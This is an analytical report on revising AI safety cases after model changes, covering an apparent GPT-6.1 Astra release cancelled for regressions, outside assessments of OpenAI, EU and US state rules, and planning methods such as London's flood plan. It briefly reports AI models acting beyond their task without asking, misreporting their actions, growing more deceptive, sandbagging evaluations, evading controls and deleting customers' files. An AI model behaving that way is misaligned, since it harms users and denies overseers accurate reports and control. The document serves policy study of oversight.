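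A small version number suggests a small change, and a developer might expect most of the old safety case to carry over. Suppose reviewers had accepted GPT-6 Astra on the basis of the five claims below. The safety case is invented, but the two failures follow from what Jain described:

| Claim accepted for GPT-6 Astra | Result for GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|
| It asks before going beyond its task | Fails |
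| It reports its actions truthfully | Fails |
| Filters block dangerous hacking requests | Needs new tests on the new model's answers |
| Monitors catch serious violations | Needs new tests, because the model is more deceptive |
| OpenAI can withdraw the model quickly | Survives |

The loss of honesty affects more than one row. If testers or customers relied on the model's summaries to decide whether it had stayed within its task, the evidence for the first claim was unreliable too. The two faults are also worse together, because a user can't correct an unauthorised action that the model doesn't report.

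Comparing the new model with the old one was still useful because it revealed the regressions. A poor comparison can be a good reason to stop a release, but a favourable one is weaker evidence for going ahead. GPT-6.1 could have matched its predecessor on every existing test and still had a new fault that none of them measured.

OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more RL and use it in future GPT-6 models. Some evidence about the base model, such as records of its training data, would remain valid. Even good results on honesty and permission would not, because further RL can change the model's behavior in both areas. GPT-6.1 also shows that more training doesn't reliably improve that behavior.

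OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal product decision, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. That may be true, but it leaves open what OpenAI would do with a popular model that had the same faults. A stated limit on deception or unauthorised actions would have made the decision a precedent. The regressions also matter for employees, because cancelling a public release doesn't settle whether the model is aligned enough to be safe for use inside the company.

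### Outside criticism and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's public accounts mostly describe how it produces and reviews safety cases. Outsiders can't use them to trace how a change affects a safety argument, which Barrett and colleagues could do to some extent with Google's scheming case. The public has seen only a broad summary of the 61-page report from the METR and Redwood review, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information.

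OpenAI has come under growing pressure to show more. In November, California sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

OpenAI responded by bringing in more outside assessors, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out what each will study. According to ITPro, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest RL run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses after training. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases and that public reports from independent assessors can give people a clearer view.

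Apollo's part comes closest to an outside test of a safety case. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training didn't reward models for subverting their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim is specific enough for one well-documented counterexample to damage it. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

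Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI also releases models so quickly that in four months it could replace the one Apollo is studying. Apollo's conclusions will therefore be most useful if they concern training methods and monitors that OpenAI keeps using.

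On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed that the whole industry should limit how far AI can surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

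Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Developers might agree, for instance, not to train a model below a certain perplexity until its monitors caught 99% of planted violations.

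Perplexity would work well as an early trigger, because a company can measure it during training, before the model has any tools. Every company would have to use the same passages and adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how it behaves, so it couldn't have revealed that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests. The company also cites the ground it lost to rivals during its September pause as a reason for common rules that would let a developer stop to repair its safety case without falling behind.

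## What the EU code and US state laws require after a change

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote their own rules for revising a safety argument and can change them. The European Union and three American states now add legal duties. The EU's rules list changes that should prompt developers to revisit the argument, including the addition of a new tool. The laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish documents, and let each developer decide how large a change requires a new document.

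### The EU code's two layers

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's page for the code, lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

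In that chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out two layers of reassessment. The lighter layer is a set of quick tests, often automated, run at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies in its safety framework. A trigger point can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, computing power at run time, or affordances, meaning what the model's surroundings let it do. The company also has to monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents.

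The company behind the hypothetical coding agent might rerun its flaw-finding puzzles every four weeks and whenever the agent gets a new tool. If the score rose from 10% to 25%, the company would have to investigate further and might need the second layer, a full risk assessment. In that assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and repeats the assessment.

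The company must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market and again whenever the Model Report needs an update. It can keep any earlier work that still applies, much as Kelly and McDermid's engineers do after tracing a change. In new tests, testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must normally run tests too.

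CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice. But the code doesn't set how many trigger points a company needs or how far apart they can be, so the lighter layer could be much more thorough at some companies than at others.

### When a Model Report needs an update

A Model Report must justify the company's conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold", which in effect form a validity boundary.

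The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through more training, additional tools or more computing power at run time.
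- People use the model differently, or have built it into other systems in new ways, and the difference is material.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the tests or suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

The list covers almost every kind of change that can make a safety case outdated. It includes new knowledge about an unchanged model, such as a better testing method.

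The deadline depends on who caused the change. A company that deliberately changes a model it sells must finish the full assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version. For anything else, such as a new jailbreak, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. The month that Clymer and colleagues allow might count as reasonable, and so might a longer period.

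The company must give the EU AI Office access to an update within five business days of approving it. It can take up to 15 more business days if the office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report with its justification. Every update includes a changelog that explains what changed and why.

There is also a regular interval. For its most capable models on the market, a company must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this in three situations:

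- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe" to an accepted one for every systemic risk.

With these exceptions, a company that releases models quickly will rarely have to make the six-month update. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, so an update would have been due on 24 May 2026. By then Anthropic had released two newer Opus models, and a third followed four days later. Opus 4.5 might no longer have counted as one of the most capable models, and if it still did, the second exception would probably have applied. Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports are stricter here because they cover every model on public sale.

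The first exception is harder to defend, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same. British nuclear operators get no such exemption for unmodified plants. The company would still have to update the report if it noticed that attackers had undermined its justification, but a regular review is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing.

### Models that count as similarly safe

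The "similarly safe or safer" rule is the code's version of a comparative claim. The company compares a model with a safe reference model, which it must know well and have no reason to think unacceptably risky. The reference model must also have gone through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code came out.

The newer model then has to meet three tests for each risk. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (within a negligible margin of error), and no known difference between the two models is likely to increase the risk materially. A model that passes doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every risk, the company can skip the six-month updates and doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

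The rule limits bio-creep because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment apparently can't become the reference for the next one. The baseline stays the same until the company completes another full assessment. The rule is weaker on the margin of error. If a model solves 30 of 300 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 14%, and a company could hide a real increase within that range. The code therefore requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, but it doesn't give a figure.

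A reference model can also lose its status, for example if it turns out to have been sandbagging. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time to keep selling a model after its main evidence has failed, although the failure might separately require the company to update the Model Report sooner.

### Reviewing the framework itself

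A Model Report covers particular models, while the framework contains the company's general rules. The company must review the framework every 12 months, counted from when it puts a model on the market. A review is due sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Examples include a change in how the company develops models, a serious incident, and safeguards that are becoming less effective.

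In the review, the company must assess whether its rules suit the models it expects to develop and sell over the next 12 months. It must also list each time it broke those rules since the last review, and explain why. Any change to the framework needs a changelog, a version number and a date, and the company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows why a company needs both kinds of review. An updated report on GPT-5.6 Sol could have described what the agents did, but it couldn't have corrected the company-wide rule that required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold.

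### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. A California State Assembly analysis (2025) calls the law a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, contains the main rule on changes. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. In that report, a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

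SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer's published framework must describe how the company decides whether a model qualifies, and the company must comply with that framework. Google's rule for repeating a full assessment compares versions of a model after further training, while OpenAI's rule covers major new features. If each company used its existing rule for SB 53, the same new tool could require a report from OpenAI but not from Google. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to disclose how they interpret the phrase.

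Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification" either.

"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so giving a tool only to employees doesn't require a transparency report. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summary doesn't have to cover a new tool that the developer hasn't assessed.

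New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's wording, including the undefined term "substantially modified", but is stricter in places. Large developers must describe their procedures "in detail", and they need the regulator's agreement to submit summaries on a schedule other than every three months. The act also has a section on rulemaking authority, which might let the regulator clarify what counts as a substantial modification.

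Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, SB 315, in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill as requiring a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. The main addition is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and some other duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

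### One new tool under all four sets of rules

Suppose the company with the coding agent plans a new feature for Monday 1 March 2027 that will let the agent log in to customers' accounts with outside cloud providers and make changes there. The model's weights stay the same. The company has signed the EU code, sells the agent in the EU and all three states, and is large enough for every rule to apply.

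| Rules | What the company must do | By when | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Redo the affected parts of the full risk assessment and update the Model Report | Before launch, with access for the AI Office within five business days of approval | Whether the tool "materially" undermines the old justification |
| California | Publish a transparency report if the tool makes this a "substantially modified" version | At or before launch | What counts as substantial, which the company's framework decides |
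| New York | The same | At or before launch | The same |
| Illinois | The same, and hire an auditor each year | Report before launch, audits from 2028 | How closely an auditor will question the company's definition |

Under the EU code, the company would find it hard to argue that nothing material had changed. The code gives additional tools as an example of a material change, and an agent that can alter outside systems can do harm in ways it couldn't before. If the Model Report had listed "the agent can't log in to outside systems" among its conditions, the company would have little argument left. The similarly safe rule wouldn't help much, because although the agent might get the same benchmark scores as before, the company could easily foresee a new route to harm.

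If the evaluators need 20 business days, they have to start by 1 February, which leaves no working day before the launch to write and approve the report. If the company approves the update on Friday 26 February, the AI Office might not get access to the result until 5 March, four days after customers start using the tool. The code requires the company to finish its argument before launch, but doesn't require anyone outside the company to read it by then.

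In the three states, the company might not have to do anything at launch. If its framework defines a substantial modification as further training, adding the tool doesn't count as one. A large developer that adopted such a definition would have to publish it, so critics could object, but the statutes set no minimum for what the definition must cover.

The rules also differ if another company builds the tool, such as a start-up that connects the same model to cloud accounts through the developer's ordinary programming interface. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build on other developers' models aren't frontier developers under New York's law. The start-up therefore has no reporting duty under that law, and the model's developer hasn't deployed anything new. Under the EU code,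 a material change in how others have integrated a model is a ground for updating its report, so the original developer has to act once it becomes aware of the change.

If the agent then breaks into a cloud provider and causes $2 million of damage, the EU code requires the company to file an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that the model was involved. California requires a "critical safety incident" to be reported within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, but this break-in might not qualify in either state. Their definitions mostly require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which for property means more than $1 billion. A smaller incident can qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU deadline therefore probably applies to many more of the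 incidents that should reopen a safety case.

### Vague terms and self-judged triggers

Words such as "materially" and "substantially" can cover changes that a precise list would miss. Samwald and colleagues argue that, because AI develops so fast, people should interpret the code according to its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A list of risky features written in 2024 might have included web browsers but missed groups of agents that send each other messages. A company could also use a precise list to work out how to stay just outside it.

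Exact numbers also go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies, but their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

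However, the company that wants to launch the tool also decides whether the change is material. Outsiders can at least apply the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard, since the AI Office could conclude that a company should have had doubts even if it had none. But the office learns about many changes from the updates themselves, so it may not find out when a company wrongly decides that it doesn't need to send one.

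The list of conditions in the Model Report could solve much of this problem if the company makes them specific enough to check. An engineer can check in a minute whether "the agent gains permission to change anything outside its container", but a condition like "a material increase in risk" would add nothing to the general rule. Companies have a reason to prefer vague conditions, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the list beforehand, whereas the FDA does have to approve planned changes to medical software.

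Illinois' audits may help from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents them as a move from relying solely on developers' own documents to independent verification. An auditor could catch a company that ignored its published definition of a substantial modification. It is less certain that the auditor could object to a definition that was too narrow, because the company would still be complying with it.

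### Enforcement and guidance

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. The Commission has issued guidelines on key concepts. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to make companies apply the code consistently. The taskforce would be a sensible place to agree on what "materially undermined" means for common changes such as new tools.

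The chairs also asked for a review of the chapter about every two years, emergency updates in exceptional cases, and continuing guidance from the AI Office as the technology develops. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments. Without such staff, the office would struggle to tell when a company should have updated a report and didn't.

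SB 53 creates civil penalties for violations, according to AGORA. But a case about a missing transparency report could be hard to win, because the state might first have to show that the company had substantially modified a model under its own definition. Illinois' penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Even $3 million is less than 0.6% of a large developer's annual revenue.

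California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The statute requires it to examine the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but doesn't list "substantially modified".

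## Iterative reframing from planning theory, tested on model releases

Under the EU code, a company must revise its Model Report when something undermines the justification in it. Sometimes the justification addressed the wrong hazard, and then new evidence for the old claims won't help. City planners and policy analysts have written about this kind of failure since the 1950s. Their work suggests an approach that can be called iterative reframing, in which people act on the best current description of the problem, watch what happens, and describe the problem again when that description stops fitting. No single author set this out as a complete method, and the people whose ideas it combines disagree on important points.

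### Where the idea comes from

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, call the problems that science can handle "tame" and those of social policy "wicked". A chess player who wants checkmate in five moves knows the task and can tell when it is done. A city that wants to reduce poverty can't describe the problem without leaning towards a remedy. If poverty comes from a lack of jobs, the city should attract employers, and if it comes from bad health, the city should build clinics. Planners never reach a final description, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They also can't easily experiment, because a motorway built as a test is hard to remove.

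Deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell is partly what Rittel and Webber call a wicked problem, because the relevant tests depend on how the developer defines the danger. Puzzles about finding software flaws are needed if the danger is an amateur with a hacking assistant, but are irrelevant if it is a crowd of agents working together. Much of a safety case is tame, though, because once the developer has decided what a filter must block, testers can count how often it does. Rittel and Webber's theory therefore applies mainly near the top of the argument, where someone chooses the hazards and how much risk to accept. Experiments are also easier with models than with motorways, at least when the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 within hours.

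Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, had already proposed a way to act without a full description of the problem. He imagines an official who has to set policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the official would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings, then rate every possible policy against the list. Lindblom thought this was possible only for very simple problems. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, pick one, and revisit the choice later. He called this "successive limited comparisons" and thought it was safer as well as easier, because each small step tests a prediction and officials can correct mistakes quickly.

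A comparative claim about a new model applies Lindblom's method to safety, and its main weakness is bio-creep. Lindblom relied on other people to prevent this drift. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later article on his theory, explains that he expected every important interest to have a watchdog who would object when officials overlooked it. That is a lot to expect in AI. Hugging Face had an obvious interest in OpenAI's hacking tests in July, but it didn't know about them and so couldn't object.

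In their 1994 book *Frame Reflection*, Donald Schön and Martin Rein argue that facts rarely settle disputes that go on for decades, such as those over abortion and welfare, because each side sees a different problem. They argue that changing the "frame", or how the problem is seen, can help when more facts don't. The argument between Anthropic and the government over Fable's jailbreak was partly about what the problem was, so another test result might not have settled it.

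Rein's later article *Primary and secondary reframing* contrasts open reframing, in which people argue from evidence and reconsider their starting point, with a less honest-looking kind, in which they hand an activity to another field with its own goals. Suppose the coding agent sometimes deletes customers' work, and the safety team passes the problem to customer support. Support staff measure complaints, so deletions that customers don't notice disappear from the figures, although the agent behaves as before.

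Chris Argyris and Schön drew the distinction closest to the one between an update and a reframing. In *Organizational Learning* (1978), they use a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room gets too cold as an example of single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would include asking whether the thermostat was set to the right temperature. A developer that strengthens a filter after a jailbreak is correcting its action, whereas one that asks whether its limit on harm was right is reexamining its goal. Argyris and Schön found that organisations are much worse at double-loop learning, partly because questioning a goal embarrasses the people who set it.

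### Two methods a developer could use

These theories explain why a plan needs revising but give little help with when to start. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a more practical method for the US Army, called assumption-based planning. It has five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out the ones that are "load-bearing", so that the plan would need major changes without them, and vulnerable, so that they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime.
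3. For each of these, choose signposts, which are events or measurements that warn of its failure.
4. Take "shaping" actions to make the failure less likely.
5. Take "hedging" actions to prepare for the failure anyway.

The secrecy claim in the coding agent's original safety case depended on the container having no network connection. This assumption was load-bearing, and it was vulnerable because customers wanted current documentation. Rising requests for web access would have been a good signpost. The company could have shaped events by locking the network setting so that changing it required a safety engineer. It could have hedged by building and attacking the gateway months before any customer needed it.

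Dewar's method starts when the plan is written, so it leaves more time for repairs than Kelly and McDermid's, which starts after something has already challenged the safety case. Like theirs, though, it misses assumptions that nobody has noticed, because an engineer can't attach a signpost to them.

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method from water management, adds a sequence of fallback plans. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes that planners commit to short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) define an "adaptation tipping point" in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* as the conditions under which an action stops meeting its objectives. Planners often draw the choices as a metro map, where each line is a course of action that ends at its tipping point and the stations show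 where they can change to another line. They watch for signals that come before the tipping point to know when to prepare the change.

A tipping point is much like the validity boundary of a safety case, and a signal is like a trigger. But planners work out the next course of action before they need it. The company selling the coding assistant might use an inability argument until the model solves 25% of the flaw-finding puzzles, then switch to a safeguards argument based on a filter, and finally sell only to vetted customers. It would build and test the filter while the inability argument still held. Without that preparation, the company would have to stop selling when it reached the boundary.

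Most published experience with pathways concerns water. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* connects Rittel and Webber's ideas with pathways and similar methods for managing water resources. Little work appears to apply these methods to AI safety cases. Developers already use some of the parts, such as Google's alert thresholds and the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy, but thresholds are only one part of a pathways map, and London's flood plan shows what the others involve.

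### How London plans for a rising river

The Thames Barrier is a row of ten steel gates across the river in east London, each weighing 3,300 tonnes, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Upstream, walls hold back ordinary high tides, and the barrier closes when the water might come over them. The walls downstream are higher because the barrier doesn't protect them.

The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, published a plan for the rest of the century in 2012. *Thames Estuary 2100* (Environment Agency, 2016) explains that the plan was based on a sea level rise of 90 cm by 2100 but could be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 m. Staff check ten indicators every five years and revise the whole plan every ten years. The indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the operation of the barrier, the number of people on the floodplain and attitudes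 to flooding.

Outsiders improved the plan before the agency adopted it. According to the Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012), respondents to a 2009 consultation pointed out contaminated land at Hadleigh Marshes, in Essex, where the draft had proposed doing less to maintain the flood defences. With less maintenance, poisonous material inside the defences could have leaked into the river, so the agency decided to maintain them at their current level. It also added an indicator for major changes that the other indicators might miss, such as a new development on the site of a future barrier.

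The key tipping point for the barrier is how often it closes. The agency wants to average at most 50 closures a year, because engineers can't maintain gates that are constantly in use. Raising the upstream walls would let higher tides through safely, so the barrier could stay open more often. The agency fixes the heights the walls must reach and uses the latest projections to work out when. If the sea rises faster, the walls must reach the same heights sooner.

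Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reported the results of the first ten years. The sea at Southend had risen by about 1.4 mm a year on average since 1911, but by 3.6 mm a year since 1990. The plan now covered 1.42 million people, 14% more than before. The agency decided to use the highest rate of rise in the new national projections, and in April 2023 it published a revised plan. Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes, which include these:

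| Part of the plan | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the upstream defences by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Raise the downstream defences by | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier by | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working by | 2070 | 2070 |
| Options for the barrier | Two favoured | All open |

Most of these changes are updates. The agency gave itself ten more years to build whatever it chooses in 2040. Because the options' costs and benefits had moved closer together, it also reopened some that it had ranked lower. But it changed the plan's purpose as well, by putting more weight on benefits besides flood protection, such as wildlife and public use of the riverside.

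Keeping several options open takes money and effort. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options and says that the agency will need rights to the land for all of them until it chooses one. In Dewar's terms, holding those rights is a hedge. An AI developer could hedge in the same way by keeping an older model ready to take over, as Claude Opus 4.8 does when Fable's classifier blocks a request.

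The plan's dates came into question again in August 2026, when the Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than expected. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion.

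If the choice comes in 2040 and the work takes 30 years, the new barrier will be ready in 2070, when the official plan calls for one. If London needs it by 2060, the choice has to come by 2030, and if London needs it by 2050, the choice had to come by 2020. The work may take less than 30 years, and the agency says only that it is assessing the options, but the timetable has little slack. The upstream walls might also help less than planned. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some people inside the agency doubt it can get enough riverside landowners to cooperate.

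This is a mixed result for the method, because a good signpost can still give a late warning if the forecast is poor. The agency was monitoring the right thing, with an indicator for the barrier's operation and a limit on closures. But in 2021 it still predicted closures from the average height of the spring tides, and was only planning to consider a method that also used river flow.

### When a developer would have to start

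The agency's sum works for a safety case too. Suppose a developer judges that its argument will fail once models are M times as capable as today's. Capability doubles every d months, and collecting new evidence and writing a new argument takes L months. The case fails after d × log₂M months, so:

latest start = d × log₂M − L

Take an invented case that fails at four times today's capability, with five months needed for new evidence:

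| Capability doubles every | The case fails in | Work must start by | Capability at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Month 8 | Month 3 | About 1.7 times today's |
| 3 months | Month 6 | Month 1 | About 1.3 times today's |
| 2 months | Month 4 | A month before today | About 0.7 times today's |

In the first row, the developer has to start when the model is less than halfway to the failure point, when most of its staff would probably think the safety case was sound. In the last row, the developer is already late. Even if it started immediately, it would have to hold back more capable models for at least a month while it finished.

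A fixed trigger is dangerous because the right level depends on the pace of progress. If the developer sets it at 1.7 times today's capability and progress then speeds up to a doubling every three months, the model reaches the trigger after two and a quarter months. The new evidence arrives five months later, more than a month after the old case has failed. The developer has to keep re-estimating the pace, as the Environment Agency does with sea-level rise.

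The tests also have to be frequent enough. With a four-month doubling and a test every two months, the last test before the month-three deadline is in month two, when capability is about 1.4 times today's. If the trigger is set higher than that, the warning won't come until month four. If a test reads 20% too low, the score reaches the trigger about 1.3 months later, because the model has to improve by a further 25% first.

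A new tool can break the assumption of smooth doubling. If engineers add one in month two that doubles what the model can do, from 1.4 to 2.8 times today's level, the model will be only two months of ordinary progress from failure, while the evidence will still take five months. The developer would then have to go without the tool or slow down.

The Environment Agency can't slow changes in the sea, but an AI developer decides when to train and release its own models. It can't stop every source of change, because it doesn't control its competitors or the attackers who find new jailbreaks. But a developer that says it had no time to revise its safety case has usually chosen not to delay training or release.

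### Does the method fit AI?

The strongest reason to use iterative reframing is that developers miss hazards at first, as OpenAI did with agents that could work together. A regular review that reopens the list of hazards gives developers a chance to look for more. The case of the contaminated marshes is a reason to invite outsiders to that review, since they know things that the planners don't.

The pace of AI development is a serious objection. At 3.6 mm a year, the sea at Southend rises by 1.8 cm between two five-year reviews, or 2% of the 90 cm in the original plan. If a developer's models double in capability every four months and its plan allows for growth from one to four times today's level, they would use up 2% of that range in about ten days. Delays also matter much more for the developer. The Environment Agency expected to publish its revised plan in 2022 and was a few months late,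 which made little difference to London. The developer's models would double in capability during a four-month delay.

Lindblom's small steps are also less useful when they come quickly, because officials need time to see what the last step did. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passed the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. A company that releases a model every two months would have released another by then, and would have to work out which of the two had caused any harm.

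A developer can't fully reframe its safety case at the pace of model releases, but most releases need only an update. The developer can save full reframings for when a model gets a new kind of access or an incident reveals a new route to harm. However, it must recognise those occasions itself, which brings back the problem of a developer judging its own changes.

AI developers also have worse measurements than flood planners. Gemini 4 Argon is much more likely than earlier models to notice when it is being tested, which could affect the results, whereas a tide gauge at Southend has no effect on the tide. Some of the best signposts may be in records that nobody has read, as Anthropic's January incident was. Flood planners have milder versions of these problems. In 2021 the Environment Agency couldn't tell whether river flows had increased or only varied by chance, and it had cancelled its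 survey of public attitudes because of the pandemic. It could still plan around those gaps because it had clear data on sea level, the most important measurement, but AI developers have no single measurement they can trust as much.

### Reframing as an excuse

A developer can also use reframing to rescue a claim that has failed. For example, the original version of the coding agent met its limit of about one destructive session in 1,000, with no failures in 3,000 trials. If a new version destroys files in 12 of 3,000 trials, or one in 250, the claim that it meets the limit has clearly failed.

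Then someone points out that in all 12 cases the customer could have restored the files from a backup. The company redefines "destructive" as "permanently destructive", and the count falls from 12 to zero. The company can call this learning from experience, and it may be right, since losing an hour is much less serious than losing a year's work, but it chose the definition after seeing which one would let it launch.

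Readers can avoid being misled if they see results for both versions under both definitions. Failures rose from 0 to 12 under the old definition and stayed at 0 under the new one. A company that publishes only the second comparison hides that its agent has become more careless, which could matter a great deal to the next customer, who has no backup.

Another useful check is whether the new definition ever counts against the company. A company that applies it only when it helps is probably making an excuse. If the new definition is based on permanent damage, the agent should fail when it corrupts a database beyond repair without deleting anything, even if the old definition ignored such cases.

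Changes that make a developer's own position harder deserve less suspicion. For example, the 2023 flood plan gave the Environment Agency less time to raise the upstream walls, and adding hazards from web access to the coding agent's case makes approval harder to get. Outsiders should look closely at the timing of a reframing that turns a failure into a pass, as critics did when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February.

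### Changing the standard separately

One reply is to separate the two decisions. The developer first reports whether the old claim holds under the old standard. If it wants a different standard, it publicly proposes one, and someone outside the company decides whether to accept it. The old standard applies until that decision is made.

The flood plan already separates these questions. The agency divides the estuary into 23 areas and publishes a policy for each. In most of central London it aims to reduce the flood risk, in many areas to the east it aims to stop the risk from growing, and in some marshes it accepts that flooding will become more frequent. If an engineer finds that a wall will be too low by 2040, that finding alone doesn't make flooding acceptable in the area. Changing the policy is a separate decision, with reasons that people can read and challenge.

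Lindblom would probably have objected. The University of Utah teaching notes *"Muddling Through"?* summarise his view that choosing goals and analysing actions are "closely intertwined". People often find out what they care about only when they face a real choice. The company might not have thought about backups until its agent deleted something, so a standard written in advance would have been cruder than one written afterwards.

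That is a good argument for letting standards change in response to evidence, but it doesn't show that the people who want to launch the product should make the changes. The company can propose the new definition based on what it saw in the trials, and someone else can decide whether to adopt it.

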